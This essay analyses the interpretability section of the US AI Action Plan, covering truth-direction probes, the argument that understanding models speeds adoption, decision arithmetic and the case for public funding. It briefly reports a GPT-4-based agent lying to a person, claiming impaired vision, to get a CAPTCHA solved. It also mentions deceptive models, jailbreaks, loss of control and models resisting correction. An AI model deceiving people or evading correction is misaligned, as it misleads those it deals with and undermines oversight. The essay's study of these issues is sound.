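# The adoption and reliability case for funding interpretability research in growth-first AI policy

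## Interpretability and its place in America's AI Action Plan

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behavior in terms people can check, mainly by examining the model's internal computations. Much of the early interest came from scientists who wanted to know how the models work and from people who worried about what the models might do. The US government now gives a different reason for funding it. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, a program for winning what the administration calls a race for global dominance in AI, treats poor understanding of AI models as an obstacle to using them. Officers who cannot predict what a system will do, for example, have reason not to use it. The adoption argument is that better understanding of AI models leads organizations to use them sooner or in more demanding settings. This argument suits a government that puts growth first, because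 acting on it requires research money but no new rules.

### Why a trained network is hard to read

The models in question are mostly large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM converts text into lists of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies and adds these numbers and passes the results to the next layer, and the last layer turns its results into a probability for every possible next word. Programmers write each line of an ordinary program for a purpose, but they do not choose the network's multipliers, known as weights. Training starts the weights at random values and repeatedly adjusts them slightly so that the network predicts real text a little better.

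Engineers can therefore look up every number in a model and still not know what any of them is for. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards, has about eight billion weights in 32 layers. As it processes text, it also produces 4,096 temporary values, called activations, per layer for each token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). "The city of Paris is in France" is eight tokens with its period, so it yields about a million activations, and they do not each stand for one idea. Researchers at first looked for single neurons, the individual units of a network, that matched a concept. But a concept may instead lie along what *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) calls a direction, a weighted combination of many neurons, and any one neuron can then take part in many concepts.

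One way to find such a direction is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and reports whether a given piece of information is present. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, did this for truth. They took statements about which country a city is in, some true and some false, each with a label. They ran every statement through Llama and recorded the activations at the final period, by which point the network has processed the whole sentence. Then, for each layer separately, they fitted a probe of the form

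p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here h is the list of 4,096 activations for one statement, μ is the average list over the training statements, and w is a list of 4,096 weights that the fitting procedure chooses. The dot product gives a single score, which the logistic function σ converts to a probability between 0 and 1. A probability near 0 means that, at least by this measure, the model represents the statement as false. The list w is the "truth direction" at that layer.

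From the fourth layer on, the probes sorted new statements of the same kind into true and false almost perfectly. The researchers then tested them on sentences with the word "not", such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." Probes from layers 4 to 10 got these almost exactly backwards, scoring true statements as false and false ones as true. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds. The early probes had apparently picked up something that goes with truth in plain sentences and against it in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark had already suggested that this could be close association. "Paris" and "France" go together, which gives the right answer for "Paris is in France" and the wrong one for "Paris is not in France." Anyone who had tested a layer-5 probe only on plain sentences would have concluded that it detected truth.

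An accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the model's activations. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and watch the output. Marks and Tegmark asked an older Llama model to label the false statement that Chicago is in Canada as TRUE or FALSE. They replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from a run in which the city was Toronto. Replacements around the end of the statement were among the few that strongly shifted the answer toward TRUE. In further experiments, they altered the model's activations and got it to treat false statements as true and true statements as false.

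Results were worse for harder statements. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions for arithmetic, or for claims such as exactly two of five listed cities being in Germany, emerge only in later layers, and that probes generalize poorly once checking a statement takes a few steps. Results also depend on where in the model a researcher looks. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) reports that probes on many attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, did no better than chance. Probes are among the simplest interpretability tools and these models are small, so the findings don't mark the limit of what interpretability can do, but they do show how much checking a reading of a model's internals needs before anyone relies on it.

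### Neighboring terms

Behavioral testers give a model inputs and score its outputs without examining its internals. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which argues that models' representations of truthfulness rest on superficial resemblance, uses such a test alongside its probes. The researchers ask the model whether a statement is correct, with A for correct and B for incorrect, and compare the probabilities of the two letters. The test and the probes address the same subject, but the test relies on the model's answer. Their results can disagree, which is much of interpretability's appeal. Marks and Tegmark cite a GPT-4-based agent that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, by claiming to be a human with impaired vision. The agent's written reasoning showed that the claim was an excuse, a clue that a tester who saw only the message to that person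 would not have had.

Explainable AI (XAI) is an older line of research, prominent from 2016 to 2022, that gives users reasons for a model's individual outputs, such as the income and debt figures that counted most in a refused loan. XAI is meant to help the person who has to act on the output, while interpretability research mostly tries to find out how the model produced it. Writers don't use these terms consistently. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) uses "interpretability" to mean that users can make sense of a system's behavior in context, which is close to what others call explainability.

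Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended when someone attacks it, for example by adding corrupted examples to its training data. In the US policy documents, AI control covers techniques for keeping AI systems to what their operators intend. Safety researchers often use "control" more narrowly, for safeguards that should hold even if the model works against them. Progress on either robustness or control does not strictly require understanding the model. An engineer can train a model to withstand known attacks, or filter its outputs, without knowing what any of its neurons do.

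### The argument in the Action Plan

The Action Plan puts three of these subjects under one heading, "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs." AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a plain-text copy in an online archive of AI policy documents, includes the passage, which consists of five sentences of argument and three recommended actions.

America's AI Action Plan bases its argument on the premise that the inner workings of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are "poorly understood." Technologists know in outline how LLMs work but "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output." This fairly describes Llama, discussed above, whose design is public but whose individual weights have obscure roles.

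The Action Plan then says that poor understanding "can make it hard to predict the behavior of any specific AI system." The word "can" is important because people often predict things they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and a model with a long record on a narrow task may be predictable enough without anyone examining its internals. Understanding becomes useful when that record is no longer a reliable guide, as in an untested situation or against an opponent searching for failures. War involves both, so the argument that poor understanding hinders prediction is more convincing for defense than for a task like sorting invoices.

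The third step in the argument is that unpredictability "can make it challenging to use advanced AI" in defense, national security and other work "where lives are at stake." The administration offers no evidence in the passage for this claim about how organizations behave, though a national security commission gave a similar warning in 2021. Commanders might hold back from using AI for other reasons, or might not hold back at all. The administration concludes that "fundamental breakthroughs" on these problems would let the United States use AI more fully in "high-stakes national security domains." *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also presents the item as a response to unpredictable AI in high-stakes national security applications.

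That is narrower than the adoption argument people often make. The plan discusses hospitals and other slow adopters under a separate heading, "Enable AI Adoption," where the administration blames slow uptake partly on "distrust or lack of understanding of the technology." This seems to mean a lack of understanding among buyers, whereas the interpretability passage is about what technologists don't understand. The administration therefore proposes different remedies for slow adoption: regulatory sandboxes, where companies can quickly deploy and test AI tools, and national standards for fields such as healthcare and energy. It recommends evaluations for regulated industries and, for critical infrastructure, secure systems with instruments that detect shifts in performance. Interpretability research may well speed adoption in a bank or a hospital, but readers have to combine several parts of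 the plan to reach that conclusion, because the administration does not draw it.

### The recommended actions and the agencies

The main recommendation is that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency lead a technology development program on interpretability, control and robustness. The AI Forge program of 2026 acts on this recommendation. The administration also wants the next National AI R&D Strategic Plan to give the three subjects priority. Finally, it asks several agencies and their academic partners to organize a hackathon in which university researchers test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities." Of these, only transparency is close to interpretability, and a hackathon is better suited to finding flaws than to basic science. None of the three recommendations has a budget or a deadline. The whole plan contains 103 recommendations,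 according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

Six bodies recur in this policy:

- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk technology research for the Pentagon.
- The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds research, mostly at universities.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurements and technical standards.
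- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), inside NIST, evaluates AI models and is the industry's main contact point in the government.
- The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and coordinates policy between agencies.
- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) prepares the president's budget request, and OSTP helps it review the research spending.

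The last two set priorities together. In September 2025, their directors sent agency heads a memo on research funding. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reported that the memo listed "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems" among the key areas for AI.

CAISI has changed its name twice. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, NIST (2025) described the commerce secretary's announced plans to reform the institute into CAISI. It is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and its listed duties lean toward evaluation, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the center's officials had been asked to also report informally to a White House office, which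 raised concerns about its independence.

### Beside deregulation, and silent on loss of control

The White House released the plan on July 23, 2025. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, noted that day that the administration frames AI dominance as a foundation of national security. The plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Interpretability appears in the first, "Accelerate AI Innovation," as the tenth of fifteen headings, between basic AI research and evaluations (page 9 of the copy Ernest Chiang posted). The pillar opens with "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation," under which agencies are to find and repeal rules that hinder AI and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding funds.

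The administration therefore groups interpretability with measures to get more AI built and used. Most of the plan's measures against dangerous models are in the third pillar, under which CAISI is to evaluate frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and to look for backdoors in systems from rival countries. Neither the interpretability passage nor these measures mention loss of control, the possibility that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. The interpretability passage presents unpredictability as a problem because it makes models hard for the military to use. Its only hint at what an unpredictable model might do if the military used it anyway is the phrase "where lives are at stake."

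A week after the plan's publication, Insurance Journal (2025) raised a related objection, that the plan does not address how artificial general intelligence and superintelligence would worsen the "black box" problem. The plan could be read more generously, since its introduction includes a promise to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI." Its wording would also allow a DARPA program on control to fund work on models that resist correction, though it does not require that work.

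Earlier federal plans addressed interpretability alongside concerns about both adoption and long-term safety. The 2019 National AI R&D Strategic Plan called explainability a key research challenge and asked for research on long-term AI safety. In the 2023 update, the National Science and Technology Council called for ways to explain and interpret model outputs, warned that uncertainty about safety and security "will stymie AI adoption," and listed existential risk from artificial general intelligence as a research topic. The Action Plan retains the concern about adoption but omits existential risk.

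## The argument that understanding a model speeds its adoption

The interpretability passage in the Action Plan condenses an argument that several people had already made at greater length, some of them in submissions to the White House while officials were drafting the plan. In full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Nobody understands the most capable AI models well enough to explain what they do.
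2. Without that understanding, nobody can predict well enough when the models will fail.
3. Organizations with a lot to lose hold back from systems whose failures they cannot predict.
4. Research can supply the missing understanding, and can do so better or sooner than other ways of making the systems safe to rely on.
5. What the research finds will persuade organizations to go ahead more often than it persuades them to stop.

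If all five premises hold, funding interpretability research speeds adoption. Whether governments should provide the funding is a separate question, since developers also pay for this research. Advocates mostly argue for the first three premises and say little about the fifth, which is the weakest.

### Who made the argument

The third premise goes back to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan body that issued its final report in 2021. NSCAI wrote in *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* that if AI systems "routinely do not work as designed" or are unpredictable in harmful ways, "leaders will not adopt them," operators will not use them, and lawmakers and the public will not support them.

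This warning is about systems that fail or behave erratically, so it would not cover an opaque system that worked reliably. Interpretability is also only a small part of the remedies NSCAI proposed. NSCAI wanted more research on security and robustness, and added that this research should advance interpretability so that users can tell whether a system is operating as intended. Most of its other technical proposals were for new ways to test AI and for system designs that limit the damage when a component fails. The aim was "justified confidence," a term from an engineering standard under which organizations need stronger grounds for confidence the more they depend on a system. NSCAI left it to the people in charge of a system to decide how much confidence is enough.

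In March 2025, Bau, McGrath and two colleagues wrote in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* that existing AI systems "cannot be effectively implemented because they suffer from unpredictable weaknesses and errors," and proposed interpretability as the main remedy. Their claim was literally wrong, since companies were adopting AI quickly at the time, but it may have been true of the most demanding uses. They compared interpretability to biochemistry, because the leading drug companies work from detailed knowledge of genes and chemistry rather than breeding new species blindly. They also compared closed AI companies to AOL, which sold access to the Internet and lost out to companies such as Google that made the web's contents usable. This second comparison stretches the meaning of interpretability, because a search engine helps people find pages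 without explaining how anything works inside. The researchers asked for sustained funding for work such as the National Deep Inference Fabric (a research service that Bau directs), for a NIST working group on interpretability and control standards, and for dedicated computing resources.

The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025), a Washington think tank, answered the same White House request on March 15. It added the argument that the world is more likely to buy from American firms if their models are more reliable than foreign ones. IFP also wrote that reliability problems, including the lack of transparency into how AI systems make decisions, hinder the rapid deployment of AI in the military. It proposed a "grand challenge" comparable in ambition to the Human Genome Project, with prizes and advance market commitments, which are government promises to buy a solution that meets set criteria.

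Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the best-known version of this argument in April 2025. *The Urgency of Interpretability* is mainly about deceptive models and misuse, and discusses adoption in one paragraph. Amodei writes that companies do not use AI in many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can fully set limits on its behavior and a few mistakes could be very harmful. He argues that better interpretability could help set bounds on the possible errors.

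In June 2025, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which publishes science policy proposals, combined these arguments in *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*. The paper opens with a changed version of the 2021 warning, in which systems "perceived as unreliable or unpredictable" will stall. FAS quotes the original wording later, but the change matters because research that only made a system look reliable would address the new version but not the original, which requires the system to work. FAS then describes how policymakers would have to either deploy opaque systems or slow down and fall behind, because AI companies expected to need 5 to 10 years to understand their models reliably, while some experts expected human-level systems as early as 2027.

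FAS made three recommendations. The first was that the government fund interpretability and name it a strategic priority in the National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which the White House soon afterward proposed to do. The second was that agencies, AI companies and interpretability organizations sign research agreements to attack high-stakes systems, find their weaknesses and study how to fix them. The third was that federal procurement favor interpretable AI, so that an agency comparing bids would count a lack of understanding of a system's inner workings against that system. This would directly create demand for interpretable systems. It would also require ranking systems by interpretability, which FAS concedes is currently hard to define, and a badly made ranking could penalize an opaque system with an excellent record. FAS acknowledges that the field has attracted skepticism and that a safety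 strategy also needs evaluations and control measures.

By then the claim was common in Washington. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank, told the White House the same month in *Securing America's AI Future* (2025) that the lack of interpretability "hinders broad-based adoption in the public sector."

### How understanding could lead to use

Understanding could lead to adoption by at least four routes, and advocates often move between them without notice. They need different kinds of research.

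The Action Plan relies on the prediction route. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives this route an economic basis. A model can answer one question well and fail on another that looks almost the same, and buyers typically know its average test score but not how reliable it is on their own task. Gans pictures the model's knowledge as pylons that hold up a bridge. Suppose the spans between pylons alternate between 2 meters and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but people crossing the bridge spend 80 percent of the walk on the long spans, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. Someone whose limit is 6 meters is right to refuse to cross, even though the published average looks safe. If they could see the pylons, they could use the short spans and avoid the long ones.

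In the full model, λ is the density of the AI system's known points and q is the user's tolerance for error. The average error is 1/(3λ), and the net benefit of using the system on a task is 1 minus the error divided by q. A user who cannot see where the system is reliable therefore adopts it only if 3λq is at least 1. Below that threshold, showing the user how reliable the system is on each task turns a non-user into a selective user. Above it, the user already relies on the system for everything, and the same information reduces use because the user drops the worst tasks. Gans assumes the user gets perfect information, which no interpretability tool provides. Confidence estimates or links to sources might also provide some of this information, so the model supports research on where AI is reliable, but not specifically research on its internals.

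Understanding a model could also speed its adoption by helping developers repair it. Amodei compares interpretability to an MRI scan: the developer scans a model, treats what is wrong and scans again. FAS lists three kinds of repair: replacing outdated facts in a model, making it forget secrets and blocking jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safeguards). It admits that the first two currently degrade the model's performance, but hopes that better understanding will reduce these side effects.

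The third way that understanding a model can speed adoption is by satisfying whoever has to approve the system. Amodei gives the example of mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions, so opacity is "literally a legal blocker." A lender may already be confident that a model works but lack an explanation that meets the legal requirement. Such an explanation need not involve discovering anything about the model's internals.

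Liability is the fourth, and the advocates barely discuss it. If a model causes harm and nobody can tell whether the developer, the company that adapted it or the operator was at fault, each has to allow for the whole loss. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after a potential extension of product liability law, which suggests that legal uncertainty can hold back a technology. Evidence of what went wrong inside a model could help settle who pays. It could also create liability, because a developer that has found a defect can no longer claim not to have known about it.

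### A worked decision

A simple calculation shows when knowing more about a system's defects leads to more use. Suppose an organization gains 1 unit from deploying a sound system and loses 20 from deploying one with a hidden defect. If p is the chance of a defect, deployment is worth (1 − p) − 20p on average, which is positive only when p is below 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. If organizations initially believe that 8 percent of such systems have a defect, none will deploy one.

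Now suppose researchers develop a test that catches 90 percent of defects and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound systems. Out of 1,000 systems, 80 are defective and 8 of those pass. Of the 920 sound systems, 828 pass. A system that passes therefore has an 8/836, or about 1 percent, chance of being defective, and organizations deploy all 836. If the test catches only 40 percent of defects, 48 defective systems pass along with the 828 sound ones, and the chance of a defect is 5.5 percent. This is still above 4.8 percent, so the research does not lead any organization to deploy.

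If organizations instead start from a 3 percent chance of a defect, they all deploy when no test is available. Out of 1,000 systems, the first test now flags 27 defective ones and 97 sound ones. A flagged system has about a 22 percent chance of being defective, so organizations stop deployment in 12.4 percent of cases. The test therefore lowers adoption here, although it raises adoption when organizations would not deploy without it.

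| Initial chance of a defect | Test | Chance after a clean result | Share deployed | Average gain per system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | None | – | 0% | 0 |
| 8% | Catches 90% | 1.0% | 83.6% | 0.67 |
| 8% | Catches 40% | 5.5% | 0% | 0 |
| 3% | None | – | 100% | 0.37 |
| 3% | Catches 90% | 0.3% | 87.6% | 0.81 |
| 3% | Catches 40% | 2.0% | 89.1% | 0.51 |

Organizations that start from 3 percent deploy fewer systems with the first test, but they are better off because their average gain more than doubles. Someone who wants AI to be useful should welcome this result, even though it is a decline when measured by the number of deployments.

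Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to test a patient before treatment. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) explains a standard model in which a test is worth doing only if the chance of disease lies between two thresholds. Outside them, no result would change the decision. The thresholds are 0.6 and 31 percent for the 90 percent test, and 1.2 and 7 percent for the 40 percent test. The weak test can therefore raise adoption only if organizations initially put the chance of a defect between 4.8 and 7 percent. Between 1.2 and 4.8 percent, it lowers adoption. This is awkward for a young field, because a tool that misses most defects can easily justify rejecting a model but is rarely good enough to justify adopting one.

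If developers repair enough of the flagged systems without damaging the sound ones, organizations can deploy everything, whether the initial chance of a defect is 8 percent or 3 percent. At 8 percent, 44 percent of flagged systems are defective, and developers would have to fix about nine in ten of those defects to bring the flagged group below the threshold. At 3 percent, they would have to fix a little under eight in ten. The fifth premise is therefore easier to defend for research that leads to repairs than for research that only detects problems.

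An economic theory of persuasion also supports the premise in cases where the decision-maker would otherwise say no. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a judge who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a defendant is guilty, and so will acquit without further evidence. Incriminating evidence can change the verdict, while exculpatory evidence leaves it the same. A prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run, and reports its result honestly, can get a conviction 60 percent of the time. A vendor whose customers are not buying is in a similar position to the prosecutor, because unfavorable evidence would not change their decision.

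In the AI example, if customers believe a system has an 8 percent chance of a defect, a vendor would pick a test that never flags a sound system and catches 42.5 percent of defects. A clean result then lowers the chance of a defect to 4.8 percent, the level at which customers are just willing to deploy. They deploy 96.6 percent of systems, more than under the 90 percent test, but their average gain is zero. A government that judged its interpretability program by adoption alone would prefer the vendor's test to the 90 percent test, even though the vendor's test is worse.

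### Whether other methods could do the same work

The fourth premise has the most alternatives. Organizations have long used testing, backup systems, insurance and trial periods to rely on machines and people they did not fully understand.

Testing is the obvious substitute for interpretability. NSCAI gave testing far more space, and the arithmetic does not require a test to look inside the model. Amodei replies that behavioral tests are unreliable for detecting deceit, and compares them to asking people whether they are terrorists. Gans's bridge example suggests a broader reply, that an average score does not show users where a model fails. Both replies have force, but Gans also suggests that evaluators could address the second by reporting the worst results by type of task alongside the average. Researchers also have to test interpretability tools, and the truth probes that failed on negated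 sentences had passed their first tests. Interpretability is most useful when it helps testers decide where to look or gives them reason to think that a result will hold in untested conditions.

Backup systems and fail-safe designs reduce the size of the loss. In the example, any safeguard that cuts the loss from 20 to below 11.5 makes deployment worthwhile at an 8 percent chance of a defect, even if nothing new is learned about the model. A human check or a simple limit on what the system can do might be enough. Redundancy helps less if the backup is another copy of the same model, because both copies will have the same defect. It also fails if the system acts faster than anyone can step in.

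Insurance can make deployment worthwhile only if the expected gain exceeds the premium. At an 8 percent chance of a defect, a fair premium is 0.08 × 20 = 1.6, which is more than the organization's expected gain of 0.92, so it still would not deploy. At 3 percent, the premium is 0.6 and the expected gain is 0.97, so insurance can persuade an organization that could not survive a large loss. The insurer needs to know the odds to set the premium, and interpretability might help it estimate them.

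A reversible trial may be the strongest alternative to interpretability research. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans compares learning in the lab, before anyone uses the technology, with learning from use. With the numbers above and next year's gains worth 90 percent of this year's, a full-scale trial is worthwhile under Gans's formula whenever the chance of a defect is below about 9.5 percent. The organization that refused at 8 percent would now go ahead without any test, because it can stop if the defect appears. This assumes that a year of use reveals every defect and that the organization can bear the loss in the meantime. If it cannot undo the deployment, immediate full adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of a defect is below about 2.6 percent. Interpretability research is therefore most valuable where mistakes are irreversible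 or a defect could stay hidden through a trial, which again describes weapons better than office software.

Expecting to learn more about a technology can even delay its adoption. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model a society that learns about a technology's risks over time, and find that the society should adopt it gradually. A single buyer can have the same reason to wait, such as a commander who expects a reliable scan for hidden defects in two years. In April 2025 Amodei bet that such a scan would exist within 5 to 10 years, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

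Supporters can also defend research that reduces adoption in the short run. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, warns that one catastrophe could set back AI as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power. If so, stopping the 27 defective systems that the test catches in the 3 percent case may protect the market for the sound ones. This is a plausible argument for interpretability, but it depends on preventing accidents, and a growth-first government would have to accept fewer deployments now to get more later.

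### Whether people act on what they learn

This argument assumes that organizations will adopt a system when the evidence favors it. In a market experiment reported in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau et al., 2026), participants could make decisions themselves or delegate them to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. When the researchers showed each system's accuracy, participants chose better systems but did not delegate more often. When the researchers revealed everything about the systems' quality, participants avoided the poor ones but still delegated only about 58 percent of decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time, which cost them around 20 percent of their potential earnings. The participants were individuals reading quality labels, not agencies reading research on a model's internals, but the result is evidence against the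 assumption that people who know a system is good will use it.

Evidence that a model is accurate may not keep users after it fails. In an experiment on financial advice, *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), participants who learned an AI adviser's accuracy were more willing to adopt it at first. Adoption then fell sharply after a single failure, and accuracy figures could make the drop larger. A vendor who could explain the failure might keep more customers, which would be a reason to want explanations as well as test scores.

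The arithmetic gives the direction of the effect only once someone supplies the initial belief, the losses and the tool's error rates. The threshold people use may also differ from the calculated one. de Rooij and colleagues found that calculations for tuberculosis favor treatment once the chance of disease reaches 2 or 3 percent, while most physicians said they would not treat below 20 to 50 percent. One possible reason is that they felt worse about harm from a treatment they had prescribed than about harm from a disease they had left untreated. An official who expects blame for a failed AI system, but none for failing to adopt one, may likewise require the chance of a defect to be far below 4.8 percent.

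## Why governments might pay for research that developers also fund

Economists usually justify public research funding by the benefits that private funders cannot collect. If interpretability research speeds adoption, the companies that sell AI have a reason to pay for it, because they would collect much of the extra revenue. The case for a growth-first government to fund it too depends on how large the remaining benefits are and which kinds of work produce them.

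### Public goods and spillovers

One person can use a public good without leaving less for others, and its provider cannot easily stop anyone from using it. A published interpretability method fits this definition well. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate a model's activations into sentences that people can read. The Anthropic researchers released their training code and trained versions for popular open models, so competitors can use the method too.

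Spillovers are benefits or harms from an activity that reach people who did not help pay for it. Anthropic's researchers published the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. An improved version, the R-lens, later appeared on the forum LessWrong. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) built that improvement into a further version and released the code. Anthropic benefited from the improvement to its technique, which gives a company some reason to publish. The benefits also cross borders, since the online demonstration of the new lens runs on Qwen, a Chinese open model. If a government funds published research to beat China, Chinese developers can use that research too.

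The owner of a closed model can withhold access to it. Customers of Claude can send it text and read the reply, but they cannot see or change the model's internal activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took many of their case studies from Claude Opus 4.6, so outsiders can copy the method but cannot repeat those studies.

To see how public goods go unfunded, suppose a method costs $10 million to develop and is worth $4 million to each of six developers. Together they would gain $24 million, so the work is worth doing, but no developer will spend $10 million to gain $4 million. A grant of a little over $6 million to any one of them would be enough to fund the work. The six could also share the cost, which would leave each about $2.3 million ahead, but each would gain more by letting the others pay and copying the result.

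Now suppose one developer has grown so large that the method is worth $12 million to it alone. It would fund the work anyway, so a public grant of $10 million would save it $10 million without producing new research. This is crowding out, in which public spending replaces private spending. A grant adds research only if the work costs more than it is worth to any single funder but less than it is worth to everyone together.

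Rivals cooperate on some of this work. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, nonprofits and universities wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) together, but sharing a list of problems costs much less than sharing a research budget. IAPS's *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a summary of another FAS memo, proposes a consortium of government, AI companies and universities with fast grants and prizes. A consortium that required members to contribute could address the problem of companies staying out.

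### The case against public money

The adoption argument undermines this case for public funding. The more interpretability research helps developers sell their models, the more of the benefit goes to them, and the more likely they are to fund the research anyway.

Developers can afford to fund interpretability research. According to Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's stock market filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. Anthropic has a dedicated interpretability team, and its *Research* page lists 35 posts under that heading, compared with 50 for alignment. Google DeepMind also has an interpretability team. OpenAI researchers published a paper in November 2025 on training small models with most of their weights set to zero, so that people can trace the remaining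 connections. None of the three companies appears to publish an interpretability budget, so outsiders can't tell how much private money government funding would add to.

Investment in startups is easier to see. Goodfire, which sells tools for understanding, editing and monitoring models, raised $50 million in April 2025. Its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names Anthropic among the investors. Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* lists the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft among its partners. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, as OpenAI staff scrambled to understand how the company's AI had caused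 security breaches.

These figures overstate spending on research, because investors' money also pays for products and sales staff, and a valuation reflects expected future profits. They do show that investors expect customers to pay for a better understanding of AI models. OpenAI's interest suggests that developers will pay a lot for it when their own models cause trouble.

The developers' own lobbying also offers weak support for public funding. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, asked the White House for public investment in measuring AI systems, managing their risks and developing expertise. Its submission does not mention interpretability, but that may be because the forum works mainly on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, rather than because it thinks interpretability needs no help.

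### What companies are likely to neglect

The stronger case for public money is that companies fund the wrong mix of research, even if they fund a lot of it. Two leading company teams have moved away from long-term work. Smith, Nanda and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could make measurable progress on. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). That team had aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. It now concentrates on work likely to matter for safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it still does some basic science.

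The Action Plan calls for "fundamental breakthroughs," so these decisions leave a gap that a government could fill. Lindsey's reasons for the change at Anthropic include the need to investigate recent misbehavior by AI models and a concern that models' written reasoning will reveal less of their thinking. These reasons make other work more urgent for a company, but they do not imply that the long-term work is worthless, which helps the case for public funding. An agency that took over the older agenda would still need a reason to expect results, such as a longer time horizon or a different method.

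Independent replication has a stronger claim to government funding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their explanations became more informative over training, according to their own evaluations. They also checked their case studies with other methods, which is good practice, but they did so themselves. No company earns much by retesting a competitor's method, even though the results can matter to everyone who uses it. Researchers doing this kind of work discovered that some truth probes fail on sentences with "not".

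Benchmarks have a similar problem. A company that builds a good test of interpretability tools pays for it, but competitors can use the test to advertise that their own tools do better. The company also has an incentive to design a test that favors its own tools. An agency that buys from several developers needs a neutral test and results for all of their models. Each developer has little reason to study the other developers' models and usually cannot access their internals.

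Some uses have no commercial market. A tool for explaining a classified targeting system may have only one possible buyer, so a startup will not build it on the chance of a sale. The Pentagon can justify paying for such a tool as a customer, without arguing that the research is a public good. This is probably the easiest way to defend the Action Plan's recommendation, which is about defense. The argument supports work on the Pentagon's own systems better than it supports a general research program.

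Developers have the least reason to fund research that could reduce their sales. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a good test for defects can reduce deployments among organizations that were already willing to deploy, while leaving those organizations better off. A developer paid per deployment would lose money from such a test. Its customers could pay for the test themselves, but each would prefer to wait for another to do so, and they would need the developer's permission to look inside the model. Someone other than the developer and its customers therefore has to fund this work. A government could, but if it does so to speed adoption, it shares the developer's conflict of interest to a lesser degree.

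### The National Deep Inference Fabric

Shared infrastructure is the clearest case of public money filling a gap. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers experiment inside large models that they could not run themselves. Just loading a model with 530 billion weights takes about a terabyte of memory on specialized chips. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 percent used models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 percent. Much more capable open models were available by then, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that the engineering burden kept many researchers from using them.

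With NDIF, the experiment travels to the model:

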